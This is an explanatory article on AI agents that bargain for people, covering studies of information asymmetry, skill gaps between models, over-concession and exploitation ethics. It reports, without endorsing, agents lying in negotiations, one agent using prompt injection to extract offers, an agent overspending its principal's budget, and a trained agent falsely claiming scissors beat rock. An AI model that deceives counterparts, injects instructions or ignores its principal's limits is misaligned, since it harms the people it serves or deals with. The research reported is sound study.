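In Liang and Xu's negotiations over the size and price of an order, only the buyer knew whether expected demand was 80 units or 40. The seller knew that the two were equally likely. The seller could produce each unit for $30, and the buyer could resell it for $60.

The best possible contract creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A high-demand buyer therefore has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, so that the seller will accept less. A low-demand buyer wants to prove that its demand is low.

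The researchers compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's moves. If the seller goes first, she makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer rejects. The low-demand buyer then proposes a smaller order, which the seller accepts. If the buyer goes first, the size of the proposed order reveals the buyer's demand, and they agree immediately.

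The following results come from 2,160 negotiations in which nine models played against themselves:

| | High demand, agents | High demand, equilibrium | Low demand, agents | Low demand, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 99.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Rounds | 2.88 | 1.00 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Efficiency before delay | 95.1% | 100% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| Efficiency after delay | 67.0% | 100% | 65.4% | 92.8% |
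| Buyer's surplus share | 55.8% | 43.1% | 51.1% | 47.1% |

Very few deals failed with either type of buyer, and delay caused most of the loss.

Buyers of both types got more than their equilibrium share, but their private information may not be the main reason. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, and varied this across four settings. In equilibrium, the buyer should get about 13% of the surplus when the seller is much more patient, and about 91% when the buyer is much more patient. The buyer agents got 40% and 71%. The more patient side did better, as in Rubinstein's model, but the splits were much closer to even than the model predicts.

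Two of the four settings favoured the seller and only one favoured the buyer, so this tendency towards an even split raised the buyers' average. When both sides were equally patient, buyers got 51.5%, almost exactly the equilibrium share. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares, and the buyer's type for 2%.

There is some evidence that high-demand buyers benefited from their secret. They got a larger share than low-demand buyers, although the equilibrium predicts the reverse. High-demand buyers posed as the other type in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers, according to a language model that classified buyers' messages and private reasoning. They also ordered 7.1% less than the most profitable quantity, as they might to hide their demand. But they openly revealed their type in 27.2% of their turns, so many of them didn't protect the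 secret.

Liang and Xu didn't run a version in which the seller knew the buyer's demand, so they can't show how much hiding it changed the split. They also told both agents the payoff formulas and exactly how patient the other was. In a real negotiation, the seller would have to guess how urgently the buyer needed the goods, and the buyer might not know its own demand so precisely.

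## Unequal skill between agents

Even when two agents have the same information and equally strong positions, one can gain far more because it bargains better. It can name a better opening price, concede more slowly, find rival buyers, or spot trades that the other agent misses, without threatening to leave or breaking an agreement.

### How a better negotiator gains

Suppose a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost always offers 40% less than she asks, and they then split the difference. The final price is always 80% of her asking price. If she asks $87.50 for the $40 item, they trade at $70. If she asks $117.50, they trade at $94, and her share of the surplus rises from 50% to 90%. The buyer gets a 20% discount both times, so he may think he did equally well. Psychologists call this influence of a first number on later ones anchoring.

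The pace of concessions also affects how the surplus is split. Suppose the seller opens at $100 and would accept as little as $40, while the buyer opens at $40 and would pay up to $100. If both give up the same fraction of the remaining distance to their limits in every round, they meet at $70. If the seller gives up a tenth each time and the buyer gives up three tenths, they meet at about $82, and the seller gets about 70% of the surplus.

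An agent can also strengthen its position by finding rival buyers. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded employees' belongings, one agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby. Several buyers were interested, and the price rose to $65. In another run, a weaker agent asked $40 for the ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

When a deal covers several issues, a skilled agent can look for things the two sides value differently. Trading on these differences can benefit both sides, but the agent that spots the trade first can propose terms that favor its own side. Suppose a job candidate would give up $5,000 in pay to start a month later, and the delay would cost the employer $1,000. If the employer's agent notices this first, it can offer the later date for $4,500 less pay, which leaves the employer $3,500 better off and the candidate $500 better off. If the candidate's agent notices first,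 it can offer to give up only $1,500, which reverses the gains.

### Five models with the same instructions

To compare models' skill, researchers have to give them the same goods, limits and instructions. Bergemann and colleagues did this in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Each of five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon. Neither side knew the other's reservation price, but both could look up past prices. All the models received the same prompt, which included expert advice such as opening aggressively and making progressively smaller concessions.

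These are the averages for the 400 listings on which a deal could benefit both sides:

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Agreement rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Agreement rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

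Surplus shares differ much more than agreement rates, especially in particular pairings. OpenAI's o3 took 61.8% of the surplus when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 11.6% when it bought from o3, close to the buyer's 10% in the $94 sale.

Sellers did better overall partly because the rules required them to post the first price. How much this helped depended on the model. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7% when o3 did.

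As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. For the $40 item, that would mean asking about $122 instead of $80. The high opening price left room for large concessions, and o3 gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. When selling, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened lower than o3 and conceded slowly, which earned it nearly as large a share but also the lowest agreement rate of any seller.

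o3 had the highest agreement rate in both roles as well as the largest shares, although hard bargaining can lose deals, as it did for the earlier seller who held out for $88. A user who chose an agent by its agreement rate would have picked the toughest bargainer of the five. The tournament doesn't prove that high opening prices caused o3's success, because the models differed in many ways and Bergemann and colleagues didn't vary the opening price on its own.

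A skilled agent can also push a weaker one into a deal that loses money, leaving the weaker agent's principal worse off than with no agent. On the 200 listings where no price could benefit both sides, o3 as the buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum price 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. It never managed this when the seller was also o3.

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small Qwen models to bargain better. They first had the models imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This roughly doubled the models' surplus share, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The agreement rate recovered, but the models lost some of the extra surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

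Yale publicised the study in December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026), but all five models in the tournament date from 2025, so its ranking is weak evidence about current models. Erdogan and colleagues' tests of newer models, described above, mostly matched each model against itself and therefore don't show how large the gaps between models are now.

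### Comparing agents with business students

Agents now bargain at least as well as trained people in some settings. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from an MBA negotiation course at an elite business school. Some cases involve only a price. Others involve several issues, such as salary, location and start date, so a good negotiator can increase the surplus as well as claim a larger share of it. The researchers measure the two separately.

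They first measured how much surplus each model created when it negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, and compared the results with those of 23 pairs of students, who averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale. They also ran each model with an added program that made it track what the other side wanted and plan each round.

| Model | On its own | With the added program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
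| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the added program, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more surplus than the students, while GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash created significantly less. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. The program helped the weaker models most and had no detectable effect on GPT-5.

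These scores don't measure how well a model would do against someone else, since two copies of the same model have the same skill. To measure that, the researchers ran matches between different models and estimated each model's skill from the difference between the two sides' surplus shares. The expected difference depends on

η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γ*x* + φ

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills, γ*x* is the effect of speaking first, and φ is the advantage that one role has over the other in that case. An S-shaped function turns η into a difference in shares between −1 and 1. Unlike a win rate, this method uses the size of each win, and it doesn't give a model credit for having had the easier role.

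The students also negotiated against agents. In 89 sessions a student sold a property to an agent, and in another 55 a student and an agent negotiated a job offer. The students had nearly finished the course and received coaching on this kind of problem just before the job negotiation. GPT-5 matched or outperformed them. The agreement rate was about 92% in both exercises.

Some of this apparent skill may be dishonesty. The researchers found lying rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for xAI's models were much lower, some in single digits. A principal who looks only at the final price can't tell whether her agent reasoned well or invented a rival offer.

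### Project Deal

In Project Deal, agents traded things that people owned and wanted to sell, whereas in simulated negotiations researchers make up the goods and the limits. Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a prompt for their agent. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

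In December 2025, Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market was real, and it was one of the two that used only Opus. Participants learned which it was after filling in a survey about all four.

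In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between models comes mainly from the two mixed markets, where Anthropic assigned the models at random, so differences in the participants or their belongings are unlikely to explain the results.

Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users and got better prices. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across markets and estimated that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. If the two effects can be added together, as the estimate assumes, an item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus.

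The gap was sometimes much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times.

The participants didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant a balanced deal and each end meant a deal that badly favoured one side, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because deals that are unfair to the buyer and deals that are unfair to the seller can average out to 4.

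Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people were equally likely to prefer either result, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, this comparison could easily miss a moderate preference for Opus.

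People may miss such a disadvantage because they see only their own deal. The bike's owner would ordinarily know that it sold for $38 but would have no way of knowing that a better agent could have got $65 from the same buyer.

The price differences don't show how the agents split the surplus. Suppose an item sells for $2.68 more because Opus represents the seller. If the seller would have accepted as little as $5 and the buyer would have paid up to $20, this moves 18% of the surplus to the seller. If their limits were $11 and $14, it moves 89%. Anthropic asked participants about prices in the interviews, but its main results are in dollars, and it may not have learned the most that a buyer would pay from a short interview.

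The estimates also cover only items that sold. Anthropic points out that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, so the price gap may overstate how much better they haggled. Their principals would still have benefited from the better search. All the participants were volunteers from one company, trading small items with colleagues using money from their employer. People might set up their agents very differently to deal with strangers or businesses.

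### How much a weaker agent can cost

*The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of negotiations between consumers' and merchants' agents, reached a similar conclusion. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

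A seller who gets $68.60 instead of $70 loses only 2% of the price, but if the item cost her $60, she loses 14% of her profit. The second figure is larger because profit is a smaller baseline than price. Neither figure is a share of the surplus, which also depends on how much the buyer would have been willing to pay. For a company that makes thousands of sales at thin margins, small differences in price can add up to a lot of money.

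The study also found that agents sometimes ignored their principals' limits. In one negotiation, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally sold for $1,000. The buyer's agent got a discount and bought it for $900, which was over budget.

### Whether good instructions can make up for a weaker model

The choice of model would matter less if people could get better deals just by writing better instructions. In Project Deal, some participants asked their agents to be friendly and others asked them to bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify participants who had asked for aggressive tactics.

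Aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell their items, as far as Anthropic could tell. They got about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The agents weren't simply ignoring instructions about style. When one participant asked for an "exasperated cowboy", his agent stayed in character throughout its negotiations.

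Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap*, published in September 2026. Employees from six offices each brought a book to give away. After a short chat about what each person liked to read, a Claude agent went to a trading floor to swap that person's book for a better one. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could score how well each agent had served its principal. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

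The choice of model again made more difference than the instructions, though the instructions may have had some effect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better than others (*AI帮你讨价还价？*, 2026).

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents to buy and sell on their behalf, then matched each agent with many opponents. Results varied systematically with who had written the instructions. The writer mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more.

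Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated with each other in the same setting, although agents don't get tired or embarrassed as people do. The gender and personality of the people who wrote the agents' instructions helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so a good negotiator doesn't necessarily write good instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue what one actually wants.

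A large competition also suggests that the wording of prompts matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited people to write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, "warmer" agents achieved better outcomes. This differs from Project Swap, where ruthless agents had a small advantage, and is closer to NegotiationArena, where telling GPT-4 to be cunning and insulting won it more games but hardly any more money.

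The results of these studies differ partly because the importance of model ability and of instructions depends on how much each varies in the experiment. Project Deal compared Anthropic's best model with its smallest, a large difference in ability, while many of the participants' requests about style differed by only a sentence or two. Instructions vary far more in a competition where people spend time refining whole prompts.

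Project Deal was also a poor test of instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggressive tactics may have had different things to sell. The best estimate is that aggressive instructions raised an item's chance of selling by 5.2 percentage points, but the data are roughly consistent with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 18. In Project Swap, the researchers varied the instructions instead of letting participants choose them, so it is better evidence that the model matters more than the instructions. But its agents were swapping books, and an instruction to bargain hard may matter more when there is a price to negotiate.

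How much instructions help may also depend on the model. In *PieArena*, the program that made agents track the other side's wishes helped weaker models a lot but GPT-5 hardly at all. Good advice can therefore close part of a gap in skill, but not all of it, since the five models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament had the same expert advice and still ended up with very different shares.

Finally, "instructions" can mean how an agent should behave or what its principal wants. Anthropic's results about aggressive tactics concern behaviour. Machine fluency is largely about conveying what one wants, and Project Swap suggests that doing this well matters too. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its principal would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little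 information about their principals, and that they traded well with what they had. A stronger model may haggle better, but it would still need its principal to tell it, for example, which books she has already read.

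## Agents that concede more than they need to

An agent that is too ready to agree can give away most of the surplus even when its counterpart doesn't outwit it. This readiness also tends to raise the agreement rate, so the agent can look more successful as its principal does worse.

Suppose a seller first asks $94 for the $40 item and comes down by $8 each time the buyer's agent refuses, until she reaches $70. Each refusal carries a 5% chance that she gives up and leaves. The buyer values the item at $100, and his agent accepts the first price at or below a fixed ceiling:

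| Agent's ceiling | Agreement rate | Buyer's share when they agree | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $94 | 100% | 10% | $6.00 |
| $86 | 95% | 23% | $13.30 |
| $78 | 90% | 37% | $19.86 |
| $70 | 86% | 50% | $25.72 |

The agent with the $70 ceiling loses about one deal in seven but earns its principal more than four times as much as the agent that always agrees. Ranking the four agents by agreement rate or efficiency would put the one that is worst for the buyer first.

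*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found a similar pattern when 216 people, several LLMs and some purpose-built statistical programs played the same bargaining games. The statistical programs earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

Conceding quickly doesn't always produce more deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer that conceded most readily got the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. They argue that good buyers use a series of offers to find out how little each seller will take, and that conceding quickly cuts this search short. That explains the buyer's small share better than why it closed so few deals.

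### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents trade concessions across several issues to their own advantage when they know the other side's priorities.

Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery time, model, interior and warranty. The researchers drew each agent's priorities at random and scored the final contract for each side, from 0 for the worst contract within its limits to 1 for its ideal. Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations:

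| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at only about 1.7 standard errors, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

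Buyers were ahead in every condition, even when neither side had the list. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers didn't get a higher price in return. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller conceded on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

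The agents understood each other. Cosentino and colleagues used an LLM to extract each agent's beliefs from its private reasoning, then compared them with the other side's five strongest priorities. Halfway through the talks, informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate, while sellers' accuracy rose more slowly.

Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior could charge more for it, but these sellers tended to offer it without raising the price.

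When an agent made this kind of concession, it rarely improved its position on its own main priorities in the same offer. If only one side had the list, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions. This measure excludes anything the other side gave back in its next offer, but the final contracts suggest that sellers never recovered what they had conceded.

The opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's interest in the price did. The researchers then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient, so making an agent write down a trade evidently doesn't make it bargain well over several rounds.

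Accommodating sellers didn't reach more agreements here either. Negotiations failed most often when only the seller had the list, although this may be chance, since the failure rate for the same condition, with no information and no required trades, was 13% in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

Cosentino and colleagues repeated the first experiment with DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025. In Erdogan and colleagues' tests, described above, some of the newer models did use information to take more of the surplus. But those agents were haggling over a single price and knew the other side's exact limit, which is much easier to exploit than a ranked list of priorities.

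### Taking the first offer

An agent can also concede too much by failing to wait for a better offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, message the businesses' agents and pay for one of the proposals they receive.

Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%.

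The leading models showed no similar preference for the business at the top of the search results. They can apparently compare options that appear together, so the problem may be that they don't wait for the other options.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, and three sellers offer it at $94, $75 and $65, in that order. An agent that accepts the first offer gains $6 for its principal, while one that waits for all three can gain $35. A rival seller strengthens the buyer's bargaining position only if the buyer's agent receives the rival's offer before buying. Bansal and colleagues warn that agents that accept the first offer would reward businesses for replying quickly instead of improving their prices or quality.

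How much this bias hurts customers depends on how good the early proposals are. When the researchers gave agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With ordinary search, showing agents 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led to more poor proposals early on, which the agents then accepted. The extra messages may also have confused the models.

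### Warmth without giving way

An agent can be friendly without conceding more than it needs to. In the MIT competition mentioned above, agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Warmer agents did better on all the key measures, including reaching deals and creating joint value. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to reach an impasse. Warmth can therefore be profitable even if it brings a smaller share of each deal. A cold seller who gets $80 for the $40 item but closes only 60% of her negotiations gains an average of $24 per negotiation, while a warm seller who gets $70 and closes 95% gains $28.50.

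An agent can thank the other side, ask what it needs and still refuse to pay $94. MIT Sloan notes that agents had to argue for their own interests as well as be warm. The competition's overall winner worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied.

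The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because participants chose their own prompts. Those who wrote warm prompts may also have prepared their agents better. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. That side is also the easiest to push into a lopsided deal.

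Another agent did well at claiming value by using prompt injection, which means embedding instructions for the other agent in an ordinary message. Its messages told counterparts to reveal what they would offer. MIT Sloan explains that this can work because developers design LLMs to follow instructions. An agent may therefore obey the other side instead of serving its principal.

### Is assistant training to blame?

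Developers usually train LLMs to be helpful assistants, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so RLHF can make a model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests, only as a candidate explanation, that training which rewards agreeableness may lead agents to concede too early or accept the other side's view of a negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues also think such training is a poor fit for bargaining.

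Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude agent ran small shops in the company's offices. In the first phase, the agent gave discounts indiscriminately, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it run the business like a friend who wants to be nice.

The company then added a second Claude agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the new agent approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so refunds and credits replaced some of the discounts and giveaways. Better prompts helped too, and staff grew tired of pressing for deals. With so many changes, the project can't show how much of the problem came from training.

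Some models are generous even when nobody presses them. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose splits in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. On average, Meta's small Llama 3.2 offered the other side 67.9% of the money, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model offered 62.3%. Both offered more than people usually do in this game.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF may have made some models too polite. But OpenAI's GPT-5 mini offered only 7.5%, so assistant training doesn't make every model generous. The larger Llama model offered about 92% at the lowest stake when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Its training was the same in both cases, so its generosity depended heavily on how the prompt described its role. Advising a person is closer to the situation of an agent with a principal.

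Lack of skill could explain some of the same behaviour. Liang and Xu attribute both lost surplus and harmful contracts to weaker capability. Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent assistants defect in nearly all one-shot social dilemmas, which doesn't fit a general eagerness to please. An agent can also take the first offer it receives without being eager to please.

The idea that assistant training makes agents concede too much is plausible but unproven. A direct test would compare how the same model negotiates before and after that training, with the same instructions. Cosentino and colleagues, Anthropic, and Araujo and Uhlig all used models that had already been through this training.

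Further training can make agents much tougher negotiators, whatever caused them to concede too much. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to earn more from its deals. The trained model extracted more than twice the surplus of much larger models such as GPT-5.4, and it still performed well against hostile opponents. But the training could have worked by making the model less agreeable, more skilled at bargaining, or both.

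### Training agents to cooperate conditionally

Training each agent to maximise its own reward can also destroy cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families this way against copies of themselves. The models became greedy in all three social dilemmas they used.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each agent has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to keep. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

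If both agents tell the truth and the one with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five and averages 27.5 points. The greedy models usually told the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the pair's total score. This produced unconditional cooperators, which keep cooperating even when the other side takes advantage of them. A conditional cooperator starts by cooperating but stops if its partner doesn't reciprocate. These are the average scores per round:

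| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Conditional cooperator | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

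Unconditional cooperators get the best score when they play copies of themselves, but against a greedy agent they do worse than if they were greedy too. A benchmark that tested agents only against their own copies would therefore rank the most exploitable agents highest. Conditional cooperators lose little against a greedy agent, and the greedy agent gains almost nothing from being greedy.

The researchers trained the conditional cooperators with a method called Advantage Alignment. An "advantage" measures how much better a move turned out than the average in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages moves according to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the other player's advantage, *A*₂:

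*A*₁ + β × *A*₂ × (weighted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

The sum gives recent rounds the most weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The term encourages moves that help the other player when the agent has been doing well and moves that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly, so the agent learns to reward cooperation and punish greed. With β set to zero, every training run ended in greedy play.

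Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs also turned greedy, which lowers the averages in the table and may explain why conditional cooperators seem to exploit unconditional ones. If those two runs scored like ordinary greedy agents, the other six would have averaged about 43 points against unconditional cooperators, and the unconditional cooperators about 44 against them.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as they could against a fixed opponent. The agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and gave up the coins. The agent trained against a conditional cooperator learned to cooperate instead.

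Prompting was less effective than training. Instructions to play tit-for-tat worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two games about dividing goods. The training method may not transfer easily to other models, though. The successful agents all came from one small Qwen model, and all three attempts to train an Olmo model ended in malformed output.

Conditional cooperation also requires a later round in which the agent can respond. In a one-off sale at $94, the buyer's agent can't punish the seller later, so it can protect itself only by refusing the price.

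## When an unequal split is exploitation

Whether a seller who gets $94 for the $40 item has exploited the buyer depends on whether she took unfair advantage of him, and philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair.

### Why the split can mislead

The simplest test for exploitation is whether the parties divide the surplus equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who gains $10 an hour from a worker with no other options. The worker needs $2 an hour to subsist, and the employer pays $3. The employer gets $7 of the $8 surplus, or 87.5%, the same share as an extortioner with a factor of 7. The unequal division seems to be what is wrong with the wage.

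The equal-split test gives an absurd result for the hiker who pays $1,000 for water in the desert. If he values his life at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing, he gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by that test he is exploiting the seller.

That result depends on how we measure the hiker's gain. If he has only $1,200 and can't borrow, the most he can pay is $1,200. By that measure, the surplus is $1,200 and the seller takes 83% of it. Researchers who test AI agents usually assign each buyer a value, such as $100, so it is unclear whether the number represents how much the buyer needs the item or how much money he has.

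An even split can also be unfair. Suppose a traveller has to sell her phone at once because a thief has robbed her hotel room. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but she would now accept $100, and the only buyer around would pay $200. A price of $150 splits the surplus equally. It is also the Nash solution, which takes each side's starting position as given, so the buyer still profits from the theft.

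### The price in a fair market

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* is central to the modern debate, compared the price with what the item would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where nobody takes special advantage of another person's ignorance or urgent need. He thought such a price might not be just in every respect but would probably not be exploitative.

John Locke had made a similar distinction in 1661. If anchors usually sell for £100, he argued, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. But a merchant may charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in one with plenty, if the buyers can afford it. The higher price of corn reflects a general shortage rather than one customer's desperation.

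By this standard, almost any division of the surplus can be fair. If many sellers offer the $40 item for $45, a buyer who pays $70 gets half the surplus but pays $25 too much. If the item is scarce and other people would pay $94 for it, $94 is a fair price even though the buyer keeps only a tenth of the surplus.

It is hard to decide which kinds of ignorance and pressure a fair market would exclude. People spend time and money acquiring information, and they may be entitled to profit from it. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but the seller isn't exploiting her. Charging a drowning person $100,000 for a rescue, however, does seem exploitative. Stanislas Richard, who criticises Wertheimer's idea on economic grounds, points out that defenders of low wages rely on it because it treats exploitation as a product of defective markets.

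Many experiments on AI agents have no market price to compare with, because the agents haggle over an invented item. Bergemann and colleagues used real listings and let the agents look up past prices, which gives a rough benchmark. But actual prices can be unfair, which is why Wertheimer used a hypothetical market.

### Need, power and past injustice

Other philosophers look at the weaker party's situation. Robert Goodin argued that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable, and that exploiters violate this duty by pressing their advantage. Allen Wood also defined exploitation as taking advantage of a vulnerability, but he denied that it is wrong by definition. He thought people usually object to it because it is shameful to do and degrading to suffer.

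Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder tie fairness to basic needs. In their view, someone who profits from another person's unmet needs without helping to meet them fails to respect that person. This view explains why exploiting the poor seems especially bad, but it doesn't work well as a general test. A rich person can buy another rich person's yacht for an unfairly low price, and two very poor people can trade fairly without being able to meet each other's needs. Benn's definition, which an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also allows someone to sell a desperate person what he needs, as long as the price is fair and reasonable.

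Nicholas Vrousalis instead emphasises domination. On his account, exploiters enrich themselves by using their power over others to get them to act, and this can be exploitation even when the resulting terms are fair. Richard Arneson replied that using someone's weakness for gain isn't obviously wrong if the terms are fair, as when a shop sells a hungry person a sandwich at the normal price.

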